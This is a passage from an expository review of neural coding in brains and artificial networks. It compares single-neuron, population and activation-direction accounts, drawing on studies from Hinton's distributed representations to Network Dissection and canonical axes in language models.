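Two other recent sets of recordings did not vary the context, but they show how much the apparent sparseness of the code depends on whether researchers test for individual items or broad categories. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* (2025) looked at individual items that patients had to remember. It found signs of a sparse code only in the hippocampus, and only for items that patients later remembered and that had raised a neuron's firing when they first appeared. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) trained a computer model to sort pictures into five broad categories using the activity of 721 hippocampal neurons. The model drew on neurons across each recorded group, which the study interprets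 as a distributed code.

The two findings are compatible. A category such as animals covers thousands of individual things, so many neurons that are selective for particular things could each carry a little information about the category. A decoder may also use neurons that the brain does not use to identify the category.

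## The case for populations of cells

Neurons as clearly tuned as concept cells are relatively uncommon, as Barrett and colleagues note. Neurons with ambiguous responses often carry a lot of information about an animal's task, especially when researchers analyse many of them together. Researchers who use single cells as the unit of explanation can say little about such neurons, except perhaps that nobody has found their trigger features yet. On the population view, these neurons don't need trigger features of their own, because the information is in the pattern across many cells.

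### What a network gains from a distributed code

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) make the classic theoretical argument in *Distributed Representations*. A distributed code has far more patterns than units (see the table in the first section). They also make the surprising point that a code can become more precise when its units respond more broadly.

Suppose a network has to record the position of a dot on a square sheet, and each unit is on whenever the dot is inside that unit's zone. In a local code the zones are small and do not overlap. With 100 units they form a 10 by 10 grid, which distinguishes ten positions along each side, and doubling that accuracy takes 400 units. Now let the zones be large overlapping circles. The dot is inside many of them at once, and the pattern changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of any circle. Larger circles put more edges in its path. For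 *n* units with zones of radius *r*, in a space of *k* dimensions,

accuracy ∝ n × r^(k − 1)

In a local code, accuracy grows only with the *k*th root of *n*. An edge in three-dimensional space takes six numbers to describe, so doubling the radius makes the code 2^5 = 32 times as accurate. The gain disappears if many dots are present at once, because it is no longer possible to tell from the active units which combination of dots activated them.

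A distributed code also generalizes without an added mechanism. In the chapter's example, someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will think it more likely that gorillas do too. Suppose each ape's pattern has one part shared by all apes and one part specific to that ape. For simplicity, let each part be a single unit, and let the network's estimate that an ape likes onions be the sum of the two units' weights, which start at zero. To learn the fact about chimpanzees, the network raises both weights to 0.5, which also raises its estimate for gorillas from 0 to 0.5 through the shared unit. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, and splits each correction equally between the two units involved, the shared weight falls to 0.25 and then to 0.125. The estimate for gorillas falls with it but stays above zero.

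A local code lacks this overlap, but the designer of a network with one unit for each kind of ape can add it by letting activity spread from the chimpanzee unit to the units for similar animals. Hinton and colleagues concede that this makes local and distributed networks hard to tell apart. In effect, they are arguing for overlap between the representations of similar things, however it arises.

Hinton and colleagues tested the effects of damage in a small simulation. A network with 20 intermediate units learned to link 20 three-letter strings to randomly chosen sets of semantic features, and got 99.9% right. They then removed one intermediate unit at a time. Over 10,000 tests, the damaged networks made 140 errors, usually spread over several words. With one unit per word, each removal would have wiped out one word completely, causing about 500 errors in total. In 83 of the 140 errors, the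 network produced exactly the meaning of another word. Hinton and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, in which a patient may see "peach" and say "apricot".

A local code can also survive damage if it keeps several copies of each unit, but a second result is harder for it to match. The team added noise to the connections, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained the network on only some of the words. The network also improved on the words left out of the retraining, although the pairings were random and had nothing in common. This happened because every connection helped store every word, so retraining on some words also repaired the connections for the others.

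### Reading a movement from many cells

In the same year, Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986) published *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, which became the first well-known case of reading a quantity from many broadly tuned cells. A monkey reached from a central button to one of eight others placed around it in three dimensions, while the team recorded neurons in the arm area of its motor cortex. Of 282 neurons, 224 followed a simple rule:

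firing rate = b + k cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction, *b* is the rate halfway between the cell's highest and lowest, and *k* is how far the rate can rise or fall from there. For one cell, *b* and *k* were both about 17, so its rate ran from almost zero to about 35 impulses per second. When this cell fires at 26 impulses per second, the movement must be about 60 degrees away from the preferred direction. But a cone of directions lies at that angle, so the cell could not identify the movement's direction even if it fired with perfect regularity.

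Georgopoulos and colleagues combined the cells by giving each one an arrow along its preferred direction. The arrow's length is the cell's firing rate minus *b*, and the arrow points the opposite way if the result is negative. The sum of the arrows is the population vector.

A two-dimensional example with four cells shows why this works. Let the cells prefer east, north, west and south, with *k* = 1, and let the arm move 30 degrees north of east. The east cell fires 0.87 above its baseline and the west cell 0.87 below. Because the west cell fires below baseline, its arrow is reversed and points east, so the two arrows add up to 1.73 east. In the same way, the north and south cells add up to 1.0 north. The sum of all four arrows points 30 degrees north of east, the same direction as the movement. The sum always matches the direction of movement exactly when the preferred directions are evenly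 spread and the cells are equally strong.

In the real data, the population vector missed the true direction by 15.8 degrees on average. With only 12 cells, the error was about 30 degrees. In preliminary work with 88 cells, the vector also predicted movements from new starting points in new directions. When the team trained an animal to wait before moving, the vector pointed towards the target during the wait.

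The population vector therefore does well at prediction, the most demanding of the three tests in the first section. The researchers added up the arrows themselves, so the result does not establish that any part of the brain does so. They also left out 58 cells that showed no preference for direction or did not fit the rule. A defender of single neurons can accept the whole result, including the need for a population to predict accurately, because each of the 224 cells can still be described by its own preferred direction.

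### Mixed selectivity and exclusive-or

Many neurons can't be labelled with a single variable because they have mixed selectivity, meaning that their activity depends on more than one variable, such as both the pitch of a tone and the reward on offer. *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes linear mixing, in which the effects of the variables add up, from nonlinear mixing, in which the effect of one variable depends on the other. Only nonlinear mixing lets a simple readout do things it could not do with cells that each respond to one variable.

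The standard illustration is exclusive-or, the rule "a or b but not both". Suppose one cell fires 1 when *a* is present and another fires 1 when *b* is present. A downstream neuron multiplies their activities by weights *u* and *v* and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold *t*. For it to fire for *a* alone and for *b* alone, *u* and *v* must each be greater than *t*, so their sum is greater than 2*t*. For it to stay silent when neither is present, *t* must be at least zero. But then *u* + *v* is also greater than *t*, so the neuron fires when both are present, and no choice of weights can make it compute exclusive-or.

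Now add a third cell that fires only when *a* and *b* occur together, so that its activity is *a* times *b*. With weights of 1, 1 and −2, the sum follows the rule exactly:

| a | b | a × b | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Hinton and colleagues had already made the point with a spelling example. "Wig" and "leg" are words, but "weg" and "lig" are not. Each of the letters w, l, i and e occurs in one word and one non-word, so no weighting of single letters can separate the words from the non-words, but units for the pairs "wi" and "le" can.

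With two pure cells, the four combinations of *a* and *b* are the corners of a square in activation space. There are 16 ways to sort the corners into two groups, and a straight line can make all of them except exclusive-or and its reverse. The third cell lifts one corner out of the plane, which turns the square into a tetrahedron, and a flat surface can then make all 16 divisions. A cell that mixed linearly, such as one that fired *a* + *b*, would leave the points in a plane. Extra cells that all responded to the same combination would not help either, so the mixing has to differ from cell to cell.

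Kaufman and colleagues point out that this flexibility has a drawback. On the square, the direction that separates *a* from not-*a* is the same whether or not *b* is present, so a readout trained in one situation works in the other, but on the tetrahedron it may not. Nonlinear mixing can also make a code more sensitive to noise, though under some conditions it makes the code less sensitive.

The example is more compatible with selective cells than its supporters sometimes imply. The added cell responds to a combination of two variables, but it is also perfectly selective for both together. Kaufman and colleagues give a similar example, in which a neuron looks mixed if an experimenter describes the task by the size and probability of a reward, but pure if the experimenter describes it by the value of the action. Four cells that each stood for one combination of *a* and *b* would form a local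 code and would also allow all 16 divisions. The argument therefore supports cells that respond to combinations, whether each cell responds to one combination or to many.

### Dimensionality and mistakes

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The Importance of Mixed Selectivity in Complex Cognitive Tasks*, looked for this flexibility in the brain. Monkeys saw two of four objects in sequence and had to remember both objects and their order. In one task, they judged whether a second sequence matched the first. In the other, they picked out the two objects by looking at them in the right order. Twelve possible sequences and two tasks gave 24 conditions. The team analysed 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain important for planning and short-term memory.

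They measured dimensionality by extending the example's count of 14 out of 16 to 24 conditions, which can be sorted into two groups in 2^24, or about 17 million, ways. The more of these groupings a linear readout can make, the higher the dimensionality. In the prefrontal recordings it was close to the maximum. They could also still decode each aspect of the trial after removing individual neurons' selectivity for that aspect. For example, a cell that fires for one object in the first task and a different object in the second may have the same average rate in both tasks, but if the object is known from other cells, this cell's firing can still be used to identify the task.

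When the monkeys made mistakes, the dimensionality collapsed. The objects could still be read from the population, but information in the nonlinear mixtures was lost.

In a later study of mice, *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023), the correct turn depended on an exclusive-or of two visual cues. Neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area important for navigation, carried 86% less information about that combination on error trials than on correct ones. The mice completed both kinds of trial in similar times, so the errors were probably not just lapses of attention. The two studies make it likely that animals use the mixtures, but neither changed the mixtures to test whether that would cause mistakes.

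### Neurons that appear untuned

If the population carries the information, a neuron that is uninformative by itself may still be useful. Suppose one neuron's activity is a signal plus random noise, and a second neuron's activity is the same noise without the signal. The second neuron has no selectivity for the signal, but subtracting its activity from the first neuron's removes the noise and leaves only the signal.

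In *Correlated Variability Modifies Working Memory Fidelity in Primate Prefrontal Neuronal Ensembles*, Leavitt, Pieper and colleagues (2017) searched for the small groups of neurons from which a linear decoder could best read the location a monkey was remembering. The best groups often included neurons that were poorly selective for location but improved the decoding through fluctuations they shared with the other neurons.

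Other neurons are only weakly tuned, and their contributions add up. Place cells in the hippocampus, which are among the best-known selective neurons, fire when an animal is in one particular spot. Kaufman and colleagues report that researchers can discard all the place cells and decode the animal's position from the remaining cells. All of these results concern what an observer can decode, which may be more than the rest of the brain uses.

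Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, tested whether neurons with different jobs come in distinct kinds. They recorded from the posterior parietal cortex of rats that were making decisions using more than one sense. Each neuron can be described by a list of numbers for how much it depends on each feature of the task, and the list can be treated as an arrow. If neurons come in kinds, these arrows should cluster more than random arrows would. Raposo and colleagues found no such clustering. The population's activity also varied along different dimensions while the rats were deciding and while they were moving, which suggests that one group of neurons can serve both purposes.

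### The population doctrine

Results like these led Saxena and Cunningham (2019) to argue, in *Towards the Neural Population Doctrine*, that the population is the essential unit of computation in many brain regions. Their evidence comes from decoding, correlations between neurons' fluctuations, the way activity evolves over time, and artificial networks. Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The Population Doctrine in Cognitive Neuroscience*, build the doctrine on five concepts. The state space has one axis per neuron, like the activation space of an artificial layer. The manifold is the part of that space that the activity occupies. Coding dimensions are directions that track some variable, and subspaces are sets of directions that can keep different kinds of information separate. Dynamics are the rules that govern how the activity changes over time.

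According to the population doctrine, the state of a population explains things that a list of labels for its cells would leave out. This is almost the reverse of Barlow's first dogma, which puts the individual cell at the right level of explanation. Recording many cells at once is neither necessary nor sufficient for the population approach. Georgopoulos and colleagues combined single-neuron recordings into a population afterwards, while a laboratory that recorded a million neurons at once and labelled each one would still be following the single-neuron approach.

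The most direct support comes from an experiment by Sadtler and others (2014), which Barrett and colleagues describe. Animals controlled a device through a decoder that translated their brain activity into commands. When the experimenters changed the decoder, the animals learned to use the new one if it required patterns within the existing manifold, but not otherwise. The manifold therefore predicted what the animals could learn, which a merely convenient summary of the data would not do.

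However, some of the population doctrine is too flexible for recordings to refute. Even a population of grandmother cells has a state space, a manifold and coding dimensions. Rotating the axes of that space does not change its distances or dimensionality, so we cannot use these measures to tell whether the individual neurons' axes are special. Anyone who claims that single cells are the wrong units has to show that these axes are not special, which is why it matters whether neurons fall into types.

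### Face cells as axes

*The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (Chang and Tsao, 2017) gives a more complicated account than the single-cell view, even for monkey face cells, which seem to suit that view well. Chang and Tsao showed monkeys 2,000 computer-generated faces that varied along 50 dimensions, half for shape and half for appearance, and recorded from 205 cells in regions that specialize in faces.

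Each cell's firing rose roughly linearly as the face moved along one axis of this 50-dimensional face space, and hardly changed along directions at right angles to that axis. The team could therefore create faces that looked very different but produced the same response in a cell. Some cells had previously seemed to respond to only a few individuals. On this account, they did so because those individuals' faces lay far along the cell's axis.

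No single cell can identify a face under such a code. Each cell gives one equation for 50 unknown numbers, so identifying a face would take at least 50 cells with different axes, even without noise. From all 205 cells, Chang and Tsao could reconstruct the faces quite accurately. The result is also awkward for the population doctrine, because reading the population depended on a precise description of each cell. A cell that mixes 50 variables still measures one quantity, even if no ordinary word names it.

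The axis is a direction in the space of faces, not in activation space, where each cell still has its own axis. Bowers could also object that the computer-generated faces were new to the monkeys, whereas the grandmother-cell theory is about familiar individuals. Still, a small number of axes explains how an animal can represent a face it has never seen.

### How mixed the cortex is

Researchers have tested for types of neurons in many brain areas, with different results. In *Sequence Learning Induces Selectivity to Multiple Task Parameters in Mouse Somatosensory Cortex* (2021), neurons in the touch cortex of well-trained mice were more alike than those in any of 10,000 randomized data sets. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* (2025) also rejected random mixing, in prefrontal cortex and in parietal cortex, where Raposo and colleagues had found no types.

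Neurons can form clusters without each cluster handling just one variable. Kaufman and colleagues describe a study of the rat orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in valuing rewards, where neurons clearly clustered but researchers could decode every task variable from every cluster.

The broadest survey is by Posani, Wang and colleagues, released as a preprint in 2024 and published in *Nature* in 2026. They analysed recordings from 43 regions of the mouse cortex, made while the mice turned a wheel to centre an image on a screen. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, a version of the preprint that covers more than 14,000 recorded units, reports that neurons fall into categories when compared across the whole cortex, but that categories within a single region are rare and limited to the primary sensory areas. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover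 Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* (2026), Posani compares this to a map of voters, which shows clear clusters from a distance and a mix of opinions close up.

In 1986, Hinton and colleagues expected much the same arrangement. They described their representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale", with separate modules for different kinds of things and distributed patterns inside each module.

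Regions with less clustering had higher dimensionality, as the argument for mixed selectivity predicts. But the 2024 version reported that a linear readout could divide the conditions in nearly every possible way in every region, including the sensory areas where neurons did form categories. So these areas lost little flexibility by having specialized neurons, at least in a task this simple. Fusi, one of the senior authors, told The Transmitter that neurons might respond differently in more emotional, real-world situations (*Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*).

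Evidence from primates fits partial mixing better than either complete specialization or complete mixing. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) found neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex that responded only to number or only to the decision, and others that combined the two. The decision occupied a low-dimensional part of the population's activity and generalized to new pairs of numbers. High-dimensional mixing tends to reduce this kind of generalization. Zhang, Aflalo and colleagues, in *Partially Mixed Selectivity in Human Posterior Parietal Association Cortex*, found mixed selectivity for body parts, but the degree of mixing depended on which variables they compared.

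Coarser measurements also support specialization. Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, trained artificial networks to predict brain-scan responses to images, without labels for what the images showed. Units in the networks became detectors for things such as faces and written words. Each point in such a scan combines signals from very many neurons, so this is evidence for specialized patches of cortex, and the cells within a patch may still differ widely.

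Khosla, Benna and colleagues (2026), in *GAC update*, blame part of the conflict on inconsistent definitions. The team includes researchers known for work on specialized regions, such as Nancy Kanwisher, and on mixed selectivity, such as Fusi. The rat orbitofrontal neurons can be called both categorical, because they cluster, and mixed, because every cluster carries every variable.

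## The case for single units in artificial networks

Researchers can record only a small sample of the cells in a brain, so it is hard to test there whether the axes of individual neurons are special. In an artificial network, they can record every unit's response to as many inputs as they like and compare the units with any other set of axes. Most of these comparisons came after researchers found a series of units, between 2011 and 2017, that seemed to detect one kind of thing without being trained to.

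### A cat neuron, lamp detectors and a sentiment neuron

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, tested whether a network could learn something like a grandmother cell from unlabeled images. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network had a billion connections, and training took three days on 1,000 machines. The training objective also rewarded sparse activity, which may have encouraged selective units.

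The team then looked for a face neuron, using 13,026 pictures of faces and about 24,000 random pictures of other things. For each neuron they tried 20 thresholds, counted an image as a face if the neuron's activation was above the threshold, and kept the best result. The best neuron was right 81.7% of the time. Similar searches found a neuron for human bodies, which was right 76.7% of the time, and the famous cat neuron, which was right 74.8% of the time.

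The famous cat neuron is a fairly weak detector. Only 35% of the test images showed cats, so always answering "no" would score 64.8%. That would produce 10,000 errors on the 28,409 images, compared with about 7,200 for the cat neuron. Le and colleagues also chose the neuron and its threshold on the same images they used to report its accuracy. This selection can't explain much of the result, because the same procedure reached only 66.0% in the network before training. When they removed images with faces from the training set, the best face neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%, slightly below that of a simple filter applied to the pixels, so the network had to see faces to develop a face neuron.

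The other pictures in the cat test were random, so the test could not distinguish a neuron that responds to cats from one that responds to furry animals in general. Le and colleagues did not remove the neuron to see what the network could no longer do, or compare the neuron with directions that combine several neurons.

Units can come to detect objects even in a network trained only to recognize scenes. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a network with AlexNet's design on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each unit, they found the 60 images that activated it most, cut out the regions responsible, and showed those regions to paid online workers. The workers named what the regions had in common and marked any that did not fit. A unit's precision is the share of its regions that did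 fit. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%.

In the last convolutional layer, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings and six to lamps, each to a different type of lamp. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54). These units can be close to a local code for objects but a distributed code for scenes, because an object such as a lamp appears in many kinds of room.

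Precision covers only the 60 images that activate a unit most strongly, so a lamp detector could have 100% precision and still miss most lamps. Zhou and colleagues partly addressed this by measuring how well units located their objects in a separate set of fully labelled photographs, and many did very well. They did not test whether scene recognition depended on the units.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent language model with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then trained a simple classifier to judge from the model's activations whether a review was positive or negative, with a penalty that pushed most of the classifier's weights to zero. They inspected the weights and found that one unit corresponded directly to sentiment. On IMDB film reviews, its activations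 formed two separate humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

The comparison shows that the other 4,095 units add little to the sentiment unit. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that the unit holds almost all of the network's information about sentiment, but the others would also add little if they held a second copy of the same information. Ruling this out would require training the classifier without the sentiment unit.

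They went further than the other two teams by changing the unit's activity. When they fixed it at 1, the network wrote positive reviews, and when they fixed it at −1, it wrote negative reviews with an occasional positive sentence. The unit therefore has a causal effect on what the network writes. But forcing a unit to an extreme value, unlike ablating it, does not show whether the network can do without it. They also analysed the unit only on reviews, so it may respond to other things in other kinds of text.

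### Random directions that look just as meaningful

The images that most activate a unit may look alike, but this is evidence that the unit is a natural part of the network only if the same is not true of directions chosen at random. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, using AlexNet and a network that reads handwritten digits. They collected the images with the highest activation for each of several units, and the images furthest along each of several random directions.

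The images shared visible features in both cases. Among the digits, for example, the images for one unit had diagonal straight strokes, and those for one random direction had loops at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that individual units are no better than random directions for finding out what a layer represents, and that the meaning seems to lie in the space as a whole.

One reason to expect this result is that a trained network tends to place similar images close together in activation space, so the few images at the far end of almost any direction are likely to look alike. The team also judged the images by eye, without a score, and some of their descriptions were loose. They described one random direction as sensitive to an "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke", and one unit as sensitive to an upper round stroke or a lower straight one. A description that allows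 two alternatives is easy to fit to a row of digits. The team acknowledged that looking at the top images does not explain how the network behaves on all the others.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement by eye with a measurement. Their method works on the feature maps of a convolutional network:

1. Collect images in which people have labelled the concepts. Bau and colleagues merged five existing data sets into one called Broden, which covers more than a thousand colours, materials, textures, object parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark individual pixels.
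2. Run all the images through the network and record each unit's feature map. Give each unit a threshold that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge the feature map to the size of the image and mark the area where the unit is above its threshold.
4. For every concept, compare the marked area with the area that people labelled. The overlap score is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one of them, with both counts summed over the images.
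5. Call the unit a detector if its score for some concept is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, keep the one with the highest score.
6. Count the different concepts that have a detector. This is the layer's number of unique detectors, so six units for lamps count once.

Suppose a unit marks 10,000 pixels and lamps cover 10,000, with 2,000 pixels in both areas. The score is 2,000/18,000, or 0.11, and the unit counts as a lamp detector. It would still count as one with only 770 shared pixels, when more than 92% of the area it marks is not lamp. This threshold is low, but a unit is unlikely to reach it by chance. A unit that marked 0.5% of the pixels at random would score about 0.005 at most, and much less for small objects.

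Bau and colleagues asked human raters to check the method's labels for units that people had already been able to interpret. In the last convolutional layer of a scene network, the raters accepted 71% of the method's labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the method's labels, because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that early units detect. A unit can respond perfectly to something and still score badly if Broden has no label for what it detects.

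### Turning the axes

Bau and colleagues used the method to test the claim about random directions. If interpretable concepts lie along most directions, a random set of axes should have about as many detectors as the units do. If training instead aligns concepts with units, rotating the axes should destroy many detectors.

Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 for a lamp, the second is 1 for a bed, and each is otherwise 0. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, one new axis measures the sum of the two activations and the other measures the second minus the first, both divided by √2. A lamp is now at (0.71, −0.71) and a bed at (0.71, 0.71). Both have the same value on the first new axis, so that axis doesn't distinguish them. But the two points are as far apart as before, and the next layer can recover the old activations by turning the axes back.

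The real experiment used the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, trained on scenes. Bau and colleagues drew a random rotation of the 256-dimensional activation space, which made each new axis a mixture of the units. If *f*(*x*) is the layer's activity for image *x*, *g* is the rest of the network and *Q* is the rotation, then

g(Qᵀ(Q f(x))) = g(f(x))

where *Q*ᵀ is the reverse rotation. A network that applies *Q*ᵀ before the next layer therefore gives the same answer as the original for every image, and its accuracy is the same. But the rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Smaller turns cost fewer detectors, and the number fell steadily as the turn increased.

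This is strong evidence that the units of this layer match human concepts much better than random directions do. A longer account of the method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), again concludes that units are significantly more interpretable than an arbitrary set of axes. The rotation also removed most of the interpretability without reducing performance, which shows that the two can vary separately.

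The result is compatible with what Szegedy and colleagues saw. They looked at a handful of images at the extreme end of each direction and described what those images shared. Bau and colleagues fixed the list of concepts in advance and measured the overlap over a whole data set, which penalizes a direction both for missing examples of a concept and for responding to other things. A random direction can have ten similar images at its far end and still match no concept well. Some random directions do pass the stricter measure, since about a fifth as many detectors remained after the rotation.

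However, the experiment compared units only with random directions. Directions chosen for their meaning, such as those a sparse autoencoder learns, might match more concepts than the units do. Counting detectors also does not show whether the network relies on them, which *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) examined.

### How selective the detectors are

To say that units match concepts better than random directions is not to say that they match them well. Gale and colleagues, a team that includes Bowers, applied several common measures of selectivity to the same units and got very different answers. These are their scores for the monarch butterfly unit described earlier:

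| Measure | What it captures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of monarchs among the 60 images that activate the unit most | 0.98 |
| Class selectivity index | How far the average activation for monarchs exceeds the average for other images | 0.92 |
| Informedness | Share of monarchs above the best threshold, minus the share of other images above it | 0.82 |
| Precision at the best threshold | Share of monarchs among all the images above it | about 0.01 |
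| Recall in the top 60 | Share of all monarchs that are among those 60 images | 0.05 |

This unit is a monarch detector by the standard of Zhou and colleagues, which is a precision above 0.75. But a threshold high enough to exclude nearly everything else also excludes 95% of the monarchs.

Another monarch unit, one layer later, had a precision of 0.97 and an index of 0.9. Only 8% of the monarch images activated it more strongly than every non-monarch image did, and no unit the team analysed did better on this test. In the small recurrent networks that Bowers and colleagues had trained to hold several words at once, every member of a category activated some units more strongly than any non-member did. Gale and colleagues suggest that image classifiers do not need such units because they process one image at a time and so avoid the superposition catastrophe. They add that the recurrent networks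 were much smaller, which could explain the difference instead.

Different measures can give different counts of selective units, and even different results for what a unit is selective for. In the later of the two layers, most units had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. For one unit in the last convolutional layer, volunteers saw dogs in the images generated to activate it, and the photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but its average activation was highest for the class "monitor".

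Gale and colleagues also examined three units that Network Dissection had identified as the best bus detectors in three more recent networks. None reached a precision of 0.75, and one had a precision of zero. This may be a little unfair to Network Dissection, because it credits a unit for detecting a bus anywhere in a picture, but the precision test used only one label per photograph. A street scene that contains a bus might therefore count as an error if its label names something else.

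The rarity of the classes also makes the strictest measures very hard to satisfy. A unit that responded reliably to orange patches with black lines would be easy to describe and useful to the network, but would fail as a monarch detector if even a few per cent of the other images had such patches. Gale and colleagues accept that some units respond to features that are more common in one class than in others, and that what counts as a "detector" is partly a question of terminology. Their criticism of the label "monarch detector" is convincing, but it weakens the rotation experiment much less, because Bau and colleagues scored the units and the random directions on the same lenient scale.

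### Why a unit's axis could be special

The rotation experiment does not explain why training would align anything with individual units. The usual explanation is that a network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately.

Imagine a network without that function. Its first layer multiplies the input by a table of weights *W*₁ and its second by *W*₂, so the output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*. Now rotate the activity between the layers by *Q*, and build the reverse rotation into the second layer's weights:

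(W₂Qᵀ)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The two networks compute the same thing with the same kind of parts. For every network with a lamp unit, infinitely many networks without one perform the task equally well, so the task alone gives no reason to expect a lamp unit.

A rectifier breaks this symmetry. Suppose the sums that reach two units are 1 and −1. The rectifier keeps the first and replaces the second with zero, which gives (1, 0). If the axes turn by 45 degrees before the rectifier, the sums become 1.41 and 0, and the rectifier doesn't change them. Turning the axes back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). So a network that applies its rectifier along other axes computes something else, unless its weights change in a more complicated way. The order of the axes still doesn't matter, because swapping two units along with their weights doesn't change what the network computes.

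*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis, and reserves the word "neuron" for them. Its contrasting example is a word embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a word. There is no reason to expect an embedding's axes to differ from any other direction. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with units but does not guarantee that they will, and the paper finds that they often don't. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports results that cast some doubt on whether trained networks have a privileged basis.

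If the nonlinearity makes the units' axes special, then a nonlinearity with different axes should align the representation with those instead. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested this with new activation functions that single out directions other than the units' axes. After training, the activations clustered around the new directions rather than the units' axes. This is better evidence for the cause of the alignment than the rotation experiment, because it changes only the supposed cause.

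Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether particular axes help a network perform its task. They trained 180 networks to sort small photographs into ten classes while also making the axes of one layer either match or differ from those of a reference network. In every layer, the networks trained to match were more accurate, and the advantage was greater in deeper layers. But the measure of matching also depended on how the whole population represented the images, so pushing a network away from the reference may have removed useful information as well as useful axes.

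### Axes that networks and brains share

Network Dissection can only find concepts that people have labelled. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) avoids labels by comparing systems with each other. If the axes are arbitrary, two networks that learn separately may represent the same information, but there is no reason to expect their individual units to correspond.

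In the test, researchers show the same inputs to two systems. For each unit in the second system, they find the unit in the first whose responses correlate most closely with its own, then average the correlations of these pairs on new inputs. They then rotate the first system's axes at random and repeat the procedure, including the search for the best matches. Rotation preserves the distances between inputs, so a lower score after rotation means that the two systems' original axes had something in common that the distances do not capture.

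Khosla and colleagues found that axes were consistent across the brains of different individuals, across networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same sense. They also found that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages. These findings extend the case for units well beyond one layer of AlexNet and make it unlikely that the alignment reflects only the choice of labels. However, some of the agreement between brains may be at a coarser level than single cells. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), which argues that such axes emerge from the constraints of the task, describes the aligned elements as units, filters or voxels. A voxel is a small block of brain tissue that contains many neurons.

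de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied the test to 12 language models. They studied the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, and its counterpart in a different design called Mamba. No nonlinear function acts on the residual stream's units one by one, so on the usual explanation its axes should be arbitrary.

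The models' original axes turned out to be slightly special. In comparisons of one model with the others, the average correlation was 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference is small, but it was positive for every pair. Rotation also reduced the match with brain scans of people reading the same sentences, by 17% in one experiment and 27% in another. The original axes also matched linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. For every type of property, they did so better than rotated axes in at least nine of the 12 models. A unit can pass such a test and still respond to many unrelated things, because it only has to carry more information about the property than a random direction would.

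Most of the effect seems to come from training. In a family of models saved at different stages of training, the advantage of the original axes averaged 0.003 before training, not reliably different from zero, and 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may be the cause. This common training algorithm scales each weight's updates separately, so it treats the units' axes differently from other directions. The residual stream might also inherit special axes from the neurons that write to it, which do have their own nonlinearity.

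De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match and scored it on data they had not used in the search. This rotation beat the original axes in all 12 models on every comparison, usually by a wide margin. In the sensory areas of the brain and in image networks, the original axes score much closer to the best rotation. They think language may make a model's representations line up less with its original axes because a single state has to hold grammar, word meaning and much else at once.

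## The case for directions in activation space

The rotation experiments in the previous section compared units with randomly chosen directions. Supporters of directions argue that particular directions in activation space are the meaningful parts of a layer, and that a neuron is just one direction among many. On this view, a lamp detector is a unit whose axis happens to line up with the direction for lamps. The detectors that researchers found are real, but they are an unrepresentative sample of the layer's meaningful directions.

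### From patterns to concept vectors

Paul Smolensky gave the idea a mathematical form in a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). He described a network's state using two sets of axes, one with an axis for each unit and the other with an axis for each meaningful pattern of activity. A change of axes converts one description into the other, and neither is more fundamental unless the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit.

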